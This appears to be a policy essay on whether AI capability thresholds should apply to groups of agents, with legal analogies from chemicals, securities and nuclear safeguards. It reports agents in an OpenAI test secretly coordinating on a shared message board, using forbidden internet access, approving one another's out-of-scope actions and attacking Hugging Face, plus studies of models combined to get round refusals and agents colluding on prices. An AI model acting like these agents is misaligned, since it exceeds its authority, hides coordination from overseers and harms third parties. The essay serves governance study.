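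OpenAI may have missed what its agents could do together because it tested isolated copies. The best evidence for this comes from the few Sol agents. One reproduced an attack method that another agent had already used, and a second took a stolen credential from the board and used it to read protected data. A model rated below Critical thus went further with the group's help than its rating might suggest. But the Sol agents played a small part, and OpenAI has not published what isolated copies of the internal model can do with budgets this large. Without that result, nobody can tell what the isolated tests would have missed.

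The other interpretation is that monitoring, alignment and containment failed, and would have failed whatever OpenAI chose to test. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to find agents using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand that agents were communicating.

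OpenAI was also not using safeguards it already had. It monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. These estimates probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked, because they are OpenAI's own and the company improved its monitors after studying the incident.

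A later experiment also supports the second reading. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking. A more capable model can therefore behave more safely than a less capable one, and a capability threshold measures only capability.

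The second reading explains more. Better monitoring or containment could have stopped the attack whether or not the group had abilities that its members lacked. A threshold for groups would have helped little while the people in charge did not know that a group existed. A stricter threshold for the model might have helped more. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in August, it began monitoring all of that model's tool use. Similar precautions for the internal model would probably have exposed the message board. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July in response to the damage from the attack, without announcing that the model had crossed any threshold.

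The group still mattered, because agents influenced one another's behaviour. One agent stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and wrote that it should not do so. Another posted an approval with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, many after noting that it was outside their task. Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea. If OpenAI had tested whether an isolated copy respected limits, it might have learned little about how that copy would respond to such messages.

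### Monitoring rules based on the model

The monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted after the attack apply to models at least as capable as Sol. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

These rules still depend on the model's capability, not on the number of agents or whether they are in contact. OpenAI can therefore apply them before a run begins, and they cover every member of a group even if nobody knows the group exists. A rule for known groups would have missed the one that attacked Hugging Face. The weakness of the current rules is that a thousand agents running a model slightly weaker than Sol don't need a monitor, even if they share everything they find, while a single Sol agent taking a test with tools does.

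OpenAI's technical report does include plans that concern groups directly. The company is training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them, and it is building tools to halt every run of a particular evaluation at once. It is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a warning. One planned trigger is unauthorized coordination between agents or between separate runs, but OpenAI has not explained how its monitors would recognise it.

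## The argument for thresholds on groups, and the objections

The case for applying capability thresholds to groups combines claims that several researchers have defended separately. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. Capability thresholds exist to prevent harm.
2. How much harm is possible depends on what an assembled system can do, and not only on the model inside it.
3. Tests of single agents do not reliably show the most that an assembled system can do.
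4. Dangerous collectives are foreseeable.
5. Therefore, some capability thresholds should apply to collectives.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. All four premises could be true and a threshold for groups could still be a waste of effort, because some easier measure might prevent the same harm. For example, OpenAI's agents formed a dangerous group in July 2026, but better monitoring would probably have stopped them whatever the company's thresholds covered. The argument also needs the premise that thresholds for groups would prevent some harm that other measures would not, and would do so with reasonable effort. People who accept the other four premises can still disagree about this one, and therefore about whether to adopt thresholds for groups.

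### Thresholds, harm and the assembled system

Few people dispute that thresholds exist to prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) treats biological thresholds as proxies for risk. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), METR examined twelve published safety policies and found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

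Thresholds also let companies hold one another to a common standard. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, its rivals come under pressure to match it. One objection to group thresholds is that outsiders might find them especially hard to verify, because test results would depend on the number of agents, their arrangement and their budget. But these details already affect test results under current policies, which don't specify them. Stating them in the threshold would make the results easier to compare.

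Goemans and colleagues and Ball and Ramakrishnan are the main defenders of the second premise, that harm depends on the whole system. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent without any dangerous non-public data about biological threats, and the other is a much weaker model with some of that data. Each might pass a test on its own, and the danger would come from using them together. They also ask why anyone should consider a system of hundreds of small models safer than one large model merely because each small model took less computing to train. Caputo (2025) writes that regulators could once roughly predict a new model's abilities from the size of its training run, but sees increasing evidence that this period is ending.

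The best objection is that the base model still limits what a group can do, because a step that no single copy can complete will also stop a thousand copies. A developer that keeps a dangerous model away from criminals therefore also keeps them from building groups out of it. Goemans and colleagues reply that capability gains from outside the model still put dangerous results within more people's reach, and they want rules for systems to complement rules for models. There is also no way to withdraw a good scaffold once its design is public, whereas a developer can withdraw access to its model.

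*From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives another reason to look beyond the model. Multi-agent systems often fail because of poor design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking, not only because the model is too weak. Fixing these faults could make a group more capable without changing the model. Nobody knows how much more capable, but the premise only requires that the system matters as well as the model, and the bottleneck objection doesn't refute that.

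### What tests of single agents can miss

The third premise has the most support in theory and the least in experiments. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define an emergent behaviour as one that a group shows but none of its members shows alone. For example, a termite colony proficiently builds a mound that one termite may be unable to build. They distinguish this from accumulation, in which many agents each contribute a little of the same thing.

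Hammond and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to emerge when a group overcomes limits that make its members safe, such as a narrow field of use or an inability to plan ahead. One tool might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third synthesise chemicals. Together they could automatically test and improve compounds, and so design ones far more dangerous than any of the tools could produce alone. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect in *actor-critic* methods, where one component chooses actions without looking ahead and another only evaluates them, yet together they can learn to plan over long periods.

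They call their discussion of emergence "necessarily quite speculative". In February 2025 they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had developed this kind of collective agency. The attack on Hugging Face may now be such a case, but nobody has tested whether it is.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a proof that safe agents can form an unsafe group. Let A be the set of abilities an agent starts with, and let cl(A), the *closure* of A, be everything it can reach by combining them. Suppose that a forbidden ability f requires two others, u₁ and u₂, at the same time. Then:

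cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

For instance, u₁ might be a password and u₂ the location of the server it opens. An agent with only one of them can't get in, but two agents that share them can. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step with joint requirements of this kind. The records came from ordinary benchmarks, so they show that such steps are common but not how often they lead to anything dangerous.

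The proof also doesn't apply to the five hundred copies in the opening example. If every copy has the same abilities and access, pooling them adds nothing, because the union of A with itself is still A. The case for testing groups of identical copies has to rest on how often each attempt succeeds, how long it takes and how much one agent can keep track of, none of which the proof covers.

Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined different models to generate code with security flaws. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time when combined with a version of Llama 2 that had lost its safeguards. Claude 3 Opus did the difficult parts that looked harmless, and Llama 2 did the simple parts that Claude 3 Opus would have refused. This is good evidence that people can get around safeguards by combining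 models. It is weaker evidence that capability tests miss anything, because developers usually run those tests with refusals turned off, and Claude 3 Opus might then have done the whole task alone.

### Whether better elicitation would be enough

A developer might therefore accept that groups can do more than their members and still prefer to improve its single-agent tests. It could give one agent the whole group's tools, access and budget, and add a wider safety margin for anything the test still misses. In Spera's model, testing one agent with both u₁ and u₂ would immediately reveal the forbidden ability. In the controlled experiments, groups also had little average advantage over single agents at roughly equal budgets.

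An experiment by Anthropic with 45 agents supports the same conclusion. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, agents coordinating through a forum found 266 software flaws, while isolated agents found 21. But the coordinated group used about four times as many tokens and searched more code. In the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the isolated agents were a better guide to how many flaws the group would find than to which ones.

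A wider margin is difficult to use because rare successes take many attempts to measure. Suppose that each copy of a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If 500 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in a thousand, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Six runs of the full group of 500 would use the same amount of computing. If all six failed, the evaluator could be equally confident that the group's success rate was below 39%, and the runs would also show whether communication helped. Testing single models against a margin wide enough to cover large groups may therefore take as much computing as testing the groups directly.

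A long test of one agent is also a poor substitute for testing a group when the group is dangerous because of its speed, as in an attack that defenders would stop within a day. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that developers can anticipate every way customers will use a model, however carefully they test it. Better elicitation would still catch much of what groups can do. The premise holds because it is only that single-agent tests are unreliable as an upper limit, but it doesn't follow that they usually miss something dangerous.

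### Failures that need no new capability

Many warnings about groups of agents concern a different problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts it neatly: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." This can be true even if the group has no ability that its members lack. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three such failures:

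- In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one agent to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft tests in which false information grew as it passed through a network, and attacks passed along chains of agents without the agents noticing. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted results for the whole group. It found that agents work well with other agents they can treat as tools, but struggle with peers that have their own goals. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues for the same reason that making AI well behaved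 one model at a time is not enough.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask what a skilled person could deliberately get the group to do. A group that can break into a hospital's network on request has a dangerous capability, even if its agents cooperate perfectly and do exactly as they are told. Two pricing agents that quietly stop competing have no new capability, because either could have set a high price alone. The forum post *survey of multi agent llm evaluations* similarly classifies tests by type of failure and, separately, by the threats that company safety policies describe.

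The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hammond and colleagues suggest, for example, automatic pauses in trading and communication rules that make groups more stable. A capability threshold would do little about a price-fixing ring or a market crash, since the group responsible might not reach any threshold. Evidence of such failures is a good reason to supervise groups, but it doesn't show that capability tests are missing something. The July attack may have involved both unwanted cooperation and a dangerous capability.

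### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the most ambitious argument that dangerous groups are foreseeable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that it would be a single system, but the paper proposes that it might first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that are not generally intelligent themselves but have complementary skills and tools.

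Their example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator combines the results. The group can do financial analysis although, as they describe it, no member can. But in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent with all the tools sometimes succeeded at financial analysis too, so the difference between the group and its members may come partly from how the designer distributed the tools.

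Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to drive the process. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialists and software that assigns each task to a suitable one. Shared communication standards help agents find and use one another's skills. General ability could then build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, since agents could buy skills from one another in a market. People could even supply missing skills, such as physical work, while the agents set the goals.

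At first, nobody might notice that a group of agents has gained abilities its members lack. Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve many kinds of problems their members can't solve alone. They would also track how hard those problems are, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents are forming a stable, closely connected core. Because the change may be gradual, they suggest watching trends as well as setting thresholds. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and describes the result as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

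Tomašev and colleagues make clear that the hypothesis is about a future network. It partly depends on individual agents having large gaps in their abilities. In December 2025 they noted that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that took people more than three hours. Models have improved greatly since then, which leaves fewer gaps for other agents to fill. But agents will still differ in their tools, data and access, even if they all run the same excellent model. A group also needs much less than general intelligence to cross a cyber threshold.

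### Whether groups are too varied to foresee

Stronger evidence for the fourth premise comes from what people and agents have already done. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-backed hacking group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Attackers will evidently build such systems when doing so is useful to them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that a group can also form without a designer. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) compares these agents to a tribe rather than a swarm because they developed shared norms and institutions. He may overstate how united they were, but developers now know that such groups can form.

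A developer may know that dangerous groups will form without knowing which ones to test. Even a few dozen agents can be arranged in too many ways to test them all, and small changes can matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that approval rates in groups running the small model Llama 3B varied by 59 percentage points depending on the order in which the agents acted. A developer that tested one order would have learned little about the others. The paper recommends reporting the whole range of results, which is practical for a few agents but not for every arrangement of several hundred.

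But a threshold doesn't have to specify how the agents are arranged. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get from it in a given time. A developer could, for example, ask what a criminal with $100,000 and one week could achieve, and let its testers choose the most effective group they can find. They might miss a better one, as testers of single agents can miss a better prompt. This approach works well for groups that people build deliberately, but less well for groups that form by accident, because nobody sets their budget or chooses their members. For those, a developer may do better to prevent unplanned communication between agents than to predict its effects.

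### Whether the rule would reach every firm

Almost any use of AI may soon involve a group of agents. The couple's wedding service runs three, an accountant's software might run ten, and a large bank could run thousands. Some definitions are broad enough to cover all of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI to include both the most capable models and "multi-agent collaboration systems" built on them. If using a group of agents were enough to trigger a legal duty, the duty would apply to ordinary firms that pose no unusual danger.

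Ball and Ramakrishnan give a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, as an example of this. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. The bill defined this so broadly that an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both documents, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

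A capability threshold is narrower because it applies to what a group can do. The wedding service would not cross a cyber threshold however many agents it used. But someone still has to find out whether a group has crossed the threshold, and testing is expensive. Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on advanced models don't extend what AI can do, and that requiring all their providers to follow the safety practices of leading developers may be neither feasible nor useful. A workable rule would therefore need a cheap way to exclude almost all groups before testing begins. It might cover only groups above a certain computing budget, or only those built for sensitive work such as finding software flaws.

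### Three conclusions one could draw

The most modest option is to keep thresholds for models but test the models in groups. A developer would ask whether its model, running as several hundred cooperating agents, could do what the threshold describes. Hammond and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, and OpenAI's use of subagents with GPT-6 Astra was a step towards them. The developer would still be responsible for acting when a threshold is crossed, and it can restrict access to the model or delay its release. However, the developer would test its own groups before release, and customers might later build more capable ones or add models from other companies.

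This approach would be most justified if well-designed groups gave similar results and customers' systems rarely did better than the developer's. One set of tests could then stand in for many systems. Existing experiments give the approach some support, because they suggest that much of what groups add comes from extra computing and speed, which a developer can reproduce. But most used small groups and harmless tasks.

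A more demanding conclusion is that assembled systems need their own thresholds. Whoever builds a system from existing models (the integrator) would then have to assess it as a developer assesses a model. Goemans and colleagues see a case for this when a system is much more capable than the model inside it, because the system's provider knows it best and can change it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) already refers to "models or systems" that reach cyber thresholds. But there are a great many integrators, and the most dangerous would ignore the rule.

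The case for separate thresholds would be stronger if a model stayed well below a threshold in its developer's best group tests but crossed it in someone else's system. This would be especially persuasive if the system combined models from several developers or used data that none of them had, because no developer could then have found the danger alone. The combined-model experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe comes close, but it mainly showed a way to get around models' refusals.

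Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The rules would apply to the developer's activities as a whole, including its security, internal use of AI and handling of secret algorithms. They compare such developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

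This would avoid some of the difficulty of defining a group. A covered developer would regularly disclose major new abilities in any of its models or systems. It would also report any major decision likely to increase those abilities substantially, whether it released a new model or built an old one into a new system. It might have to report a move from five cooperating agents to five hundred, even if the model stayed the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applied only to developers whose models had dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. A rule based on spending applies regardless of test results, but a legal threshold for groups could also discourage testing, since a company that never tested its agents together would never find that they had crossed it.

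Developers might try to escape the threshold by dividing their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the attempt would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems outside the largest companies. This gap is serious for groups of agents, because a criminal organisation could run thousands of copies of a freely available model for far less than $1 billion. Goemans and colleagues add that requiring companies to hold licences may protect the established ones from competition, and that internal safety procedures can turn into box-ticking.

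The case for regulating companies would be stronger if most dangerous groups formed inside large developers, as the one in July did, and if poor monitoring and containment were usually the cause. Serious harm by smaller organisations using groups of widely available models would weaken it. The idea has some political support in the United States. Lawfare reports that executive branch officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics fear that the industry would control this body or that its rules would stifle development.

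These approaches can work together. A spending limit determines which companies have duties, but it doesn't establish when an ability is dangerous enough to require a halt. Even a regulated company would need capability thresholds for that, and it would still have to decide how many agents to test. On present evidence, the best starting point is to test models in groups under the existing thresholds, with company-wide rules for what developers do internally. Separate thresholds for assembled systems would add most where an integrator can create a danger that the model's developer could not have found, but there is not yet a clear public example of that.

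## Which agents should be counted together

A threshold for groups of agents needs a rule for where a group ends. Otherwise an owner could stay below a size limit by describing a thousand agents as a hundred groups of ten. The boundary could depend on common control, a common goal, communication, shared resources or a shared model, but none of these works well alone. The most workable rule would count agents together when their results are pooled and they share a controller or a goal. Size limits can help to choose which of these groups to test, but they can't show which are dangerous, because a group's capability isn't the sum of its members' capabilities.

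### Five tests for the boundary

The *common control* test counts together all the agents that one person or organisation directs. It is easy to apply inside a company, and it identifies somebody who can stop the agents. But a large bank might run thousands of agents on unrelated jobs, and the test would count them as one group. It would also fail to group the agents of ten criminals who each run a hundred and share what they find.

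The *common goal* criterion groups agents that work towards the same result, whoever owns them. It puts the criminals' agents in one group, but the grouping depends on how broadly someone describes the goal. All of the bank's agents share a goal if the goal is making the bank money, but even agents in a close team have different goals if each agent's task counts as its goal.

The *communication* test counts agents together if they can affect what one another do or know. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, uses this test to define a multi-agent system. Any channel counts, including a file that several agents read and edit. According to the report, office agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars or code, even though nobody connected them on purpose. Taken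 literally, the test could link most of the agents on the internet. It also misses isolated copies whose results a person collects, even though 200 separate attempts can achieve far more than one.

*Shared budget or infrastructure* groups agents that draw on the same money, computing allowance, servers or software services. Bills and server records make this fairly easy to check. A shared service may also give agents an unintended way to communicate. But unrelated customers often share cloud servers, and one group can spread its spending over many accounts.

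The *same underlying model* test groups all the copies of one model. These copies are worth tracking because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a single flaw can cause the same failure in all of them at once. But the copies don't necessarily help one another, and the test leaves out any group that mixes models.

### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six cases. The last column gives the answer that makes sense for a capability threshold, where the aim is to count agents that could achieve something dangerous together.

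| Case | Control | Goal | Communication | Budget or infrastructure | Model | Count together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies under one orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One user linking two companies' models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Budget only | No | Yes |
| Agents of rival firms trading in a market | No | No | Yes | Marketplace only | Perhaps | Usually not |
| Isolated agents that find a way to communicate | Yes | Not at first | Once they find a channel | Yes | Usually | Yes |
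| A series of agents passing on a shared memory for months | Yes | Yes | Yes, from earlier to later agents | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Unrelated customers using one model | No | No | No | Infrastructure only | Yes | No |

The thousand copies are an easy case because every test gives the same answer. Sharing a model can't be the rule for counting agents together, because it would fail for the user who links two companies' models. Each company sees only its own half of the work, and counting the copies of either model would leave out the other half.

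The communication test handles the trading agents badly because it would merge every firm in the market into one group, even though the agents only exchange offers and don't pool what they learn. They can still produce effects that no firm chose. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes simulated markets in which pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level, although they communicated only by responding to each other's prices. In an experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, populations of agents developed a strong preference for one name over others, although no agent showed that preference individually. Since such effects need no new capability, a cyber threshold can treat the firms separately until their agents start to share tools or discoveries.

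When isolated agents find a way to communicate, the size of the group depends on which agents count as members and when they are counted. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) puts the number of agents in the July attack on Hugging Face at roughly 1,200, which is the number that used the message board. Only about 700 joined the attack, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in the test.

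If agents were counted together only once they had communicated, there would have been no group to count until the board existed. It would be safer to presume that agents with one owner form a group if they share a service they can write to, unless the owner has checked that they can't use it to reach one another. This puts the burden on the owner, who can isolate the agents, and gives the owner a reason to do so.

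When agents run one after another, a count taken at any single moment would include only one of them. Yet the last agent may have months of discoveries by the earlier ones to draw on. The owner might also switch to a better model halfway through, and a test that groups agents by model would then split the series in two just as it became more capable.

Agents run by unrelated customers should not be counted together. The developer can cut off any of these customers, but it doesn't direct their work, and they gain nothing from one another's results. Counting their agents together would also put every popular model over any limit on the number of agents. Unrelated customers can be hard to identify, though, because a single criminal with fifty accounts looks much like fifty separate customers.

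Common control gives a sensible answer in all six cases, which makes it tempting as the only test. But it still lumps together the bank's unrelated agents and misses the ten cooperating criminals. A combined rule deals with both. It would count agents together if:

- their results are pooled, because they use one another's work or because a person or program collects it; and
- one party controls them, or they work towards a common goal.

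The bank's agents remain separate as long as they don't use each other's results. The criminals' agents form one group because they share findings and a goal, and the trading agents meet neither part of the second condition. Somebody still has to judge what counts as a common goal, but only for agents with different owners that already pool their work.

### Chemicals: adding shares of a limit

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide when several small things amount to one large one. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976, covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Each substance has its own limit. If a site holds no substance above its limit, the operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its limit, Q, and adds the results. The rules apply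 if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) lists a lower limit of 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for unnamed substances in the same toxicity class. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of the others is at 60% of each limit. The rules apply because the fractions add up to more than 1 (0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2).

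Operators calculate separate sums for dangers to health, physical dangers such as explosions, and dangers to the environment, so they don't add a toxic gas to an explosive. A rule for AI agents should likewise assess cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities separately, because a group halfway to each threshold is not close to either.

The limit for a flammable liquid can depend on its temperature and pressure, so an operator treats the same liquid under different conditions as several substances. Similarly, a model with a debugger and access to a company's network should have a different weight from the same model in a chat window. Operators may leave out a substance held at 2% of its limit or less, but only if its location means it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site. That condition matters for agents too, because an agent that uses very little computing power may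 hold the password that all the others need.

For chemical plants, the European Union draws the boundary around the whole location under one operator's control, including shared infrastructure. Authorities must then identify neighbouring sites that could make an accident at one another more likely or more serious, known as "domino effects". This is a useful model for groups of agents, where an assessment could start with what one party controls and then look for links to others that could add to the danger. Distance is a less reliable guide to those links than it is for chemical plants, because agents on different continents can share a password in seconds.

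### Shares: investors who act together

In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. Two investors with 3% each could avoid disclosure if the law counted them separately, so it treats people who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares as a group that owns everything its members own. The agreement need not be written, as a law firm explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Group Formation Risks for Institutional Investors* (2026), and a court can infer it from circumstantial evidence.

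In September 2025, for example, a federal court in New York let a shareholder's case continue against investors in a cartoon company. Their trades had brought in about $500 million, and the shareholder alleged that together they had acquired more than 10% of the company. The evidence included messages about one another's plans and the investors' joint work before they signed the deal. In an earlier case, a common contract negotiated by a common lawyer was not enough to count investors together. Similarly, two firms buying the same scaffold from one supplier would be a poor reason to count their AI agents together.

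The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, says that investors who merely exchange views do not form a group. But they may form one if a large investor privately tells others about a coming disclosure to make them buy, and they buy because of it. Someone who receives the tip joins the group only if they buy. This sensibly keeps ordinary conversation out of the count, and a similar rule could exclude an agent that reads a shared message and ignores it. The rule would be too narrow if it also excluded an agent that posts a useful discovery and then stops, since the others can still build on its work.

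Courts are more willing to suspect that investors are acting as a group when they trade in identical or very similar ways, but copies of one model may behave alike simply because they are copies, so similar behaviour is little evidence that they are cooperating. Records of messages and shared files would be better evidence, and owners of agents can often keep these more completely than investors keep notes of their phone calls.

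Securities rules also show how people avoid reporting thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) adds up a person's holdings whatever form they take and contains a clause against schemes to evade reporting. Even so, the SEC noted in the Federal Register (2023) that some investors could avoid reporting by selling shares before the end of the year, when holdings were counted. Under Seveso III, by contrast, a site can fall under the rules even if it exceeds a limit only briefly. Seveso III is the better precedent for agents, because an owner can start a thousand of them and shut them all down within hours.

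### Nuclear material: a quantity that triggers suspicion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for processing losses and are not the critical mass, which is the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

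Inspectors also look for *protracted diversion*, in which a country removes small amounts of nuclear material that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. A count of agents needs a similar rule for agents that run one after another and pass on a shared memory. It could add up all their pooled work over, say, the past 30 days, instead of counting the agents running now.

The choice of quantity depends partly on how much checking people can afford. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it already lacks money. A limit on groups of agents would involve the same trade-off between missing dangerous groups and checking too many harmless ones.

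Nuclear accounting also weights material by quality. Inspectors convert uranium enriched to at least 1% into "effective kilograms" by multiplying its weight by the square of its enrichment. A hundred kilograms enriched to 5% count as 0.25 effective kilograms, and the same weight enriched to 90% counts as 81. Regulators could weight agents too, so that ten copies of a leading model count for more than ten copies of a weak one. But they would need to revise the weights and limits for agents with each generation of models, whereas uranium's properties don't change and the IAEA still uses the uranium quantities it set out in 1980.

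### Why two 60% agents do not make 120%

Suppose that a cyber threshold is a 50% chance of breaking into a certain kind of system within a week. Two agents each have a 30% chance alone, which puts each at 60% of the threshold. Added as Seveso III adds chemicals, they would reach 120%. What they would reach in practice depends on how their abilities fit together:

- If they have the same blind spots and always succeed or fail together, their joint chance is still 30%, or 60% of the threshold.
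- If they work separately and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, or 102% of the threshold.
- If one is good at finding flaws and the other at exploiting them, they might succeed 90% of the time, or 180% of the threshold.
- If they waste effort or mislead each other, they might succeed only 20% of the time, or 40% of the threshold.

The two agents' separate scores are not enough to determine which of these results applies, because they don't measure how the agents interact. Evaluators can learn that only by running the agents together. Mixing chemicals can also create a danger that neither has alone, but the Seveso sum is used only to determine which sites the rules cover. Once a site has to produce a safety report, the operator must assess the actual hazard of what it holds. A count of agents could likewise be used only to determine which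 groups someone has to test.

### Limits on the number of agents

The simplest method is to count the agents themselves. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Tom Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, proposed in September that governments outlaw large swarms. He argues that people need to stay involved in what agents do, and that they can do so only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or team could keep track of more. He also doubts that people can leave the tracking to other agents, as researchers at Google DeepMind hope to do.

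His limit would be easy to understand, and nobody would have to measure a capability before applying it. It would catch the opening example's five hundred copies and most groups that are dangerous because of their speed. It would also have prohibited the 950 agents that searched DNA databases for Anthropic and the group that solved the Navier-Stokes problem. It would affect programmers first. Reid and colleagues found that organisations seldom connect agents on purpose, but that coding products already start worker agents to handle parts of a task. A programmer may not know how many are running.

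A limit of ten would be easy to avoid. An owner could run nine agents at a time, replace each as it finished, and use a thousand on the same project in a week. The owner could also divide a hundred agents into groups of nine or fewer that read the same file. Counting pooled work over a period would close both loopholes. It still wouldn't catch a single very capable agent, and criminals would ignore the law, as Davenport's example of hackers directing swarms suggests. His proposal makes more sense as a limit on unsupervised agents than as a capability threshold, because his argument is about what people can follow. Ten agents that each act once an hour are easier to supervise than one that acts a thousand times a minute.

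*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring agents instead of counting them, with maximum "agency levels" and a mandatory stop for any system above them. This would cover a single capable agent, which Davenport's limit misses. But if regulators measured each agent separately, every agent in a group could stay under the maximum while the group did much more than any of them could alone.

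### Limits on computing and time

Inference compute, the computing used to run a model, is harder to disguise than the number of agents. An owner can relabel ten agents as one, but the agents still need about the same number of chips. None of the training-compute rules compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) contains a duty that depends on inference, but some proposals for international agreements do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, two of which would prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, with licensing or monitoring from 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸.

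If a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and an agent writes 100 tokens a second, the agent uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, ignoring the text it reads. Five thousand such agents would reach the lowest of the four limits, and five million would reach the highest. The about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been well below all four. These proposals are mainly about much more powerful AI, and a limit low enough to cover a dangerous group of hacking agents would also cover many ordinary businesses.

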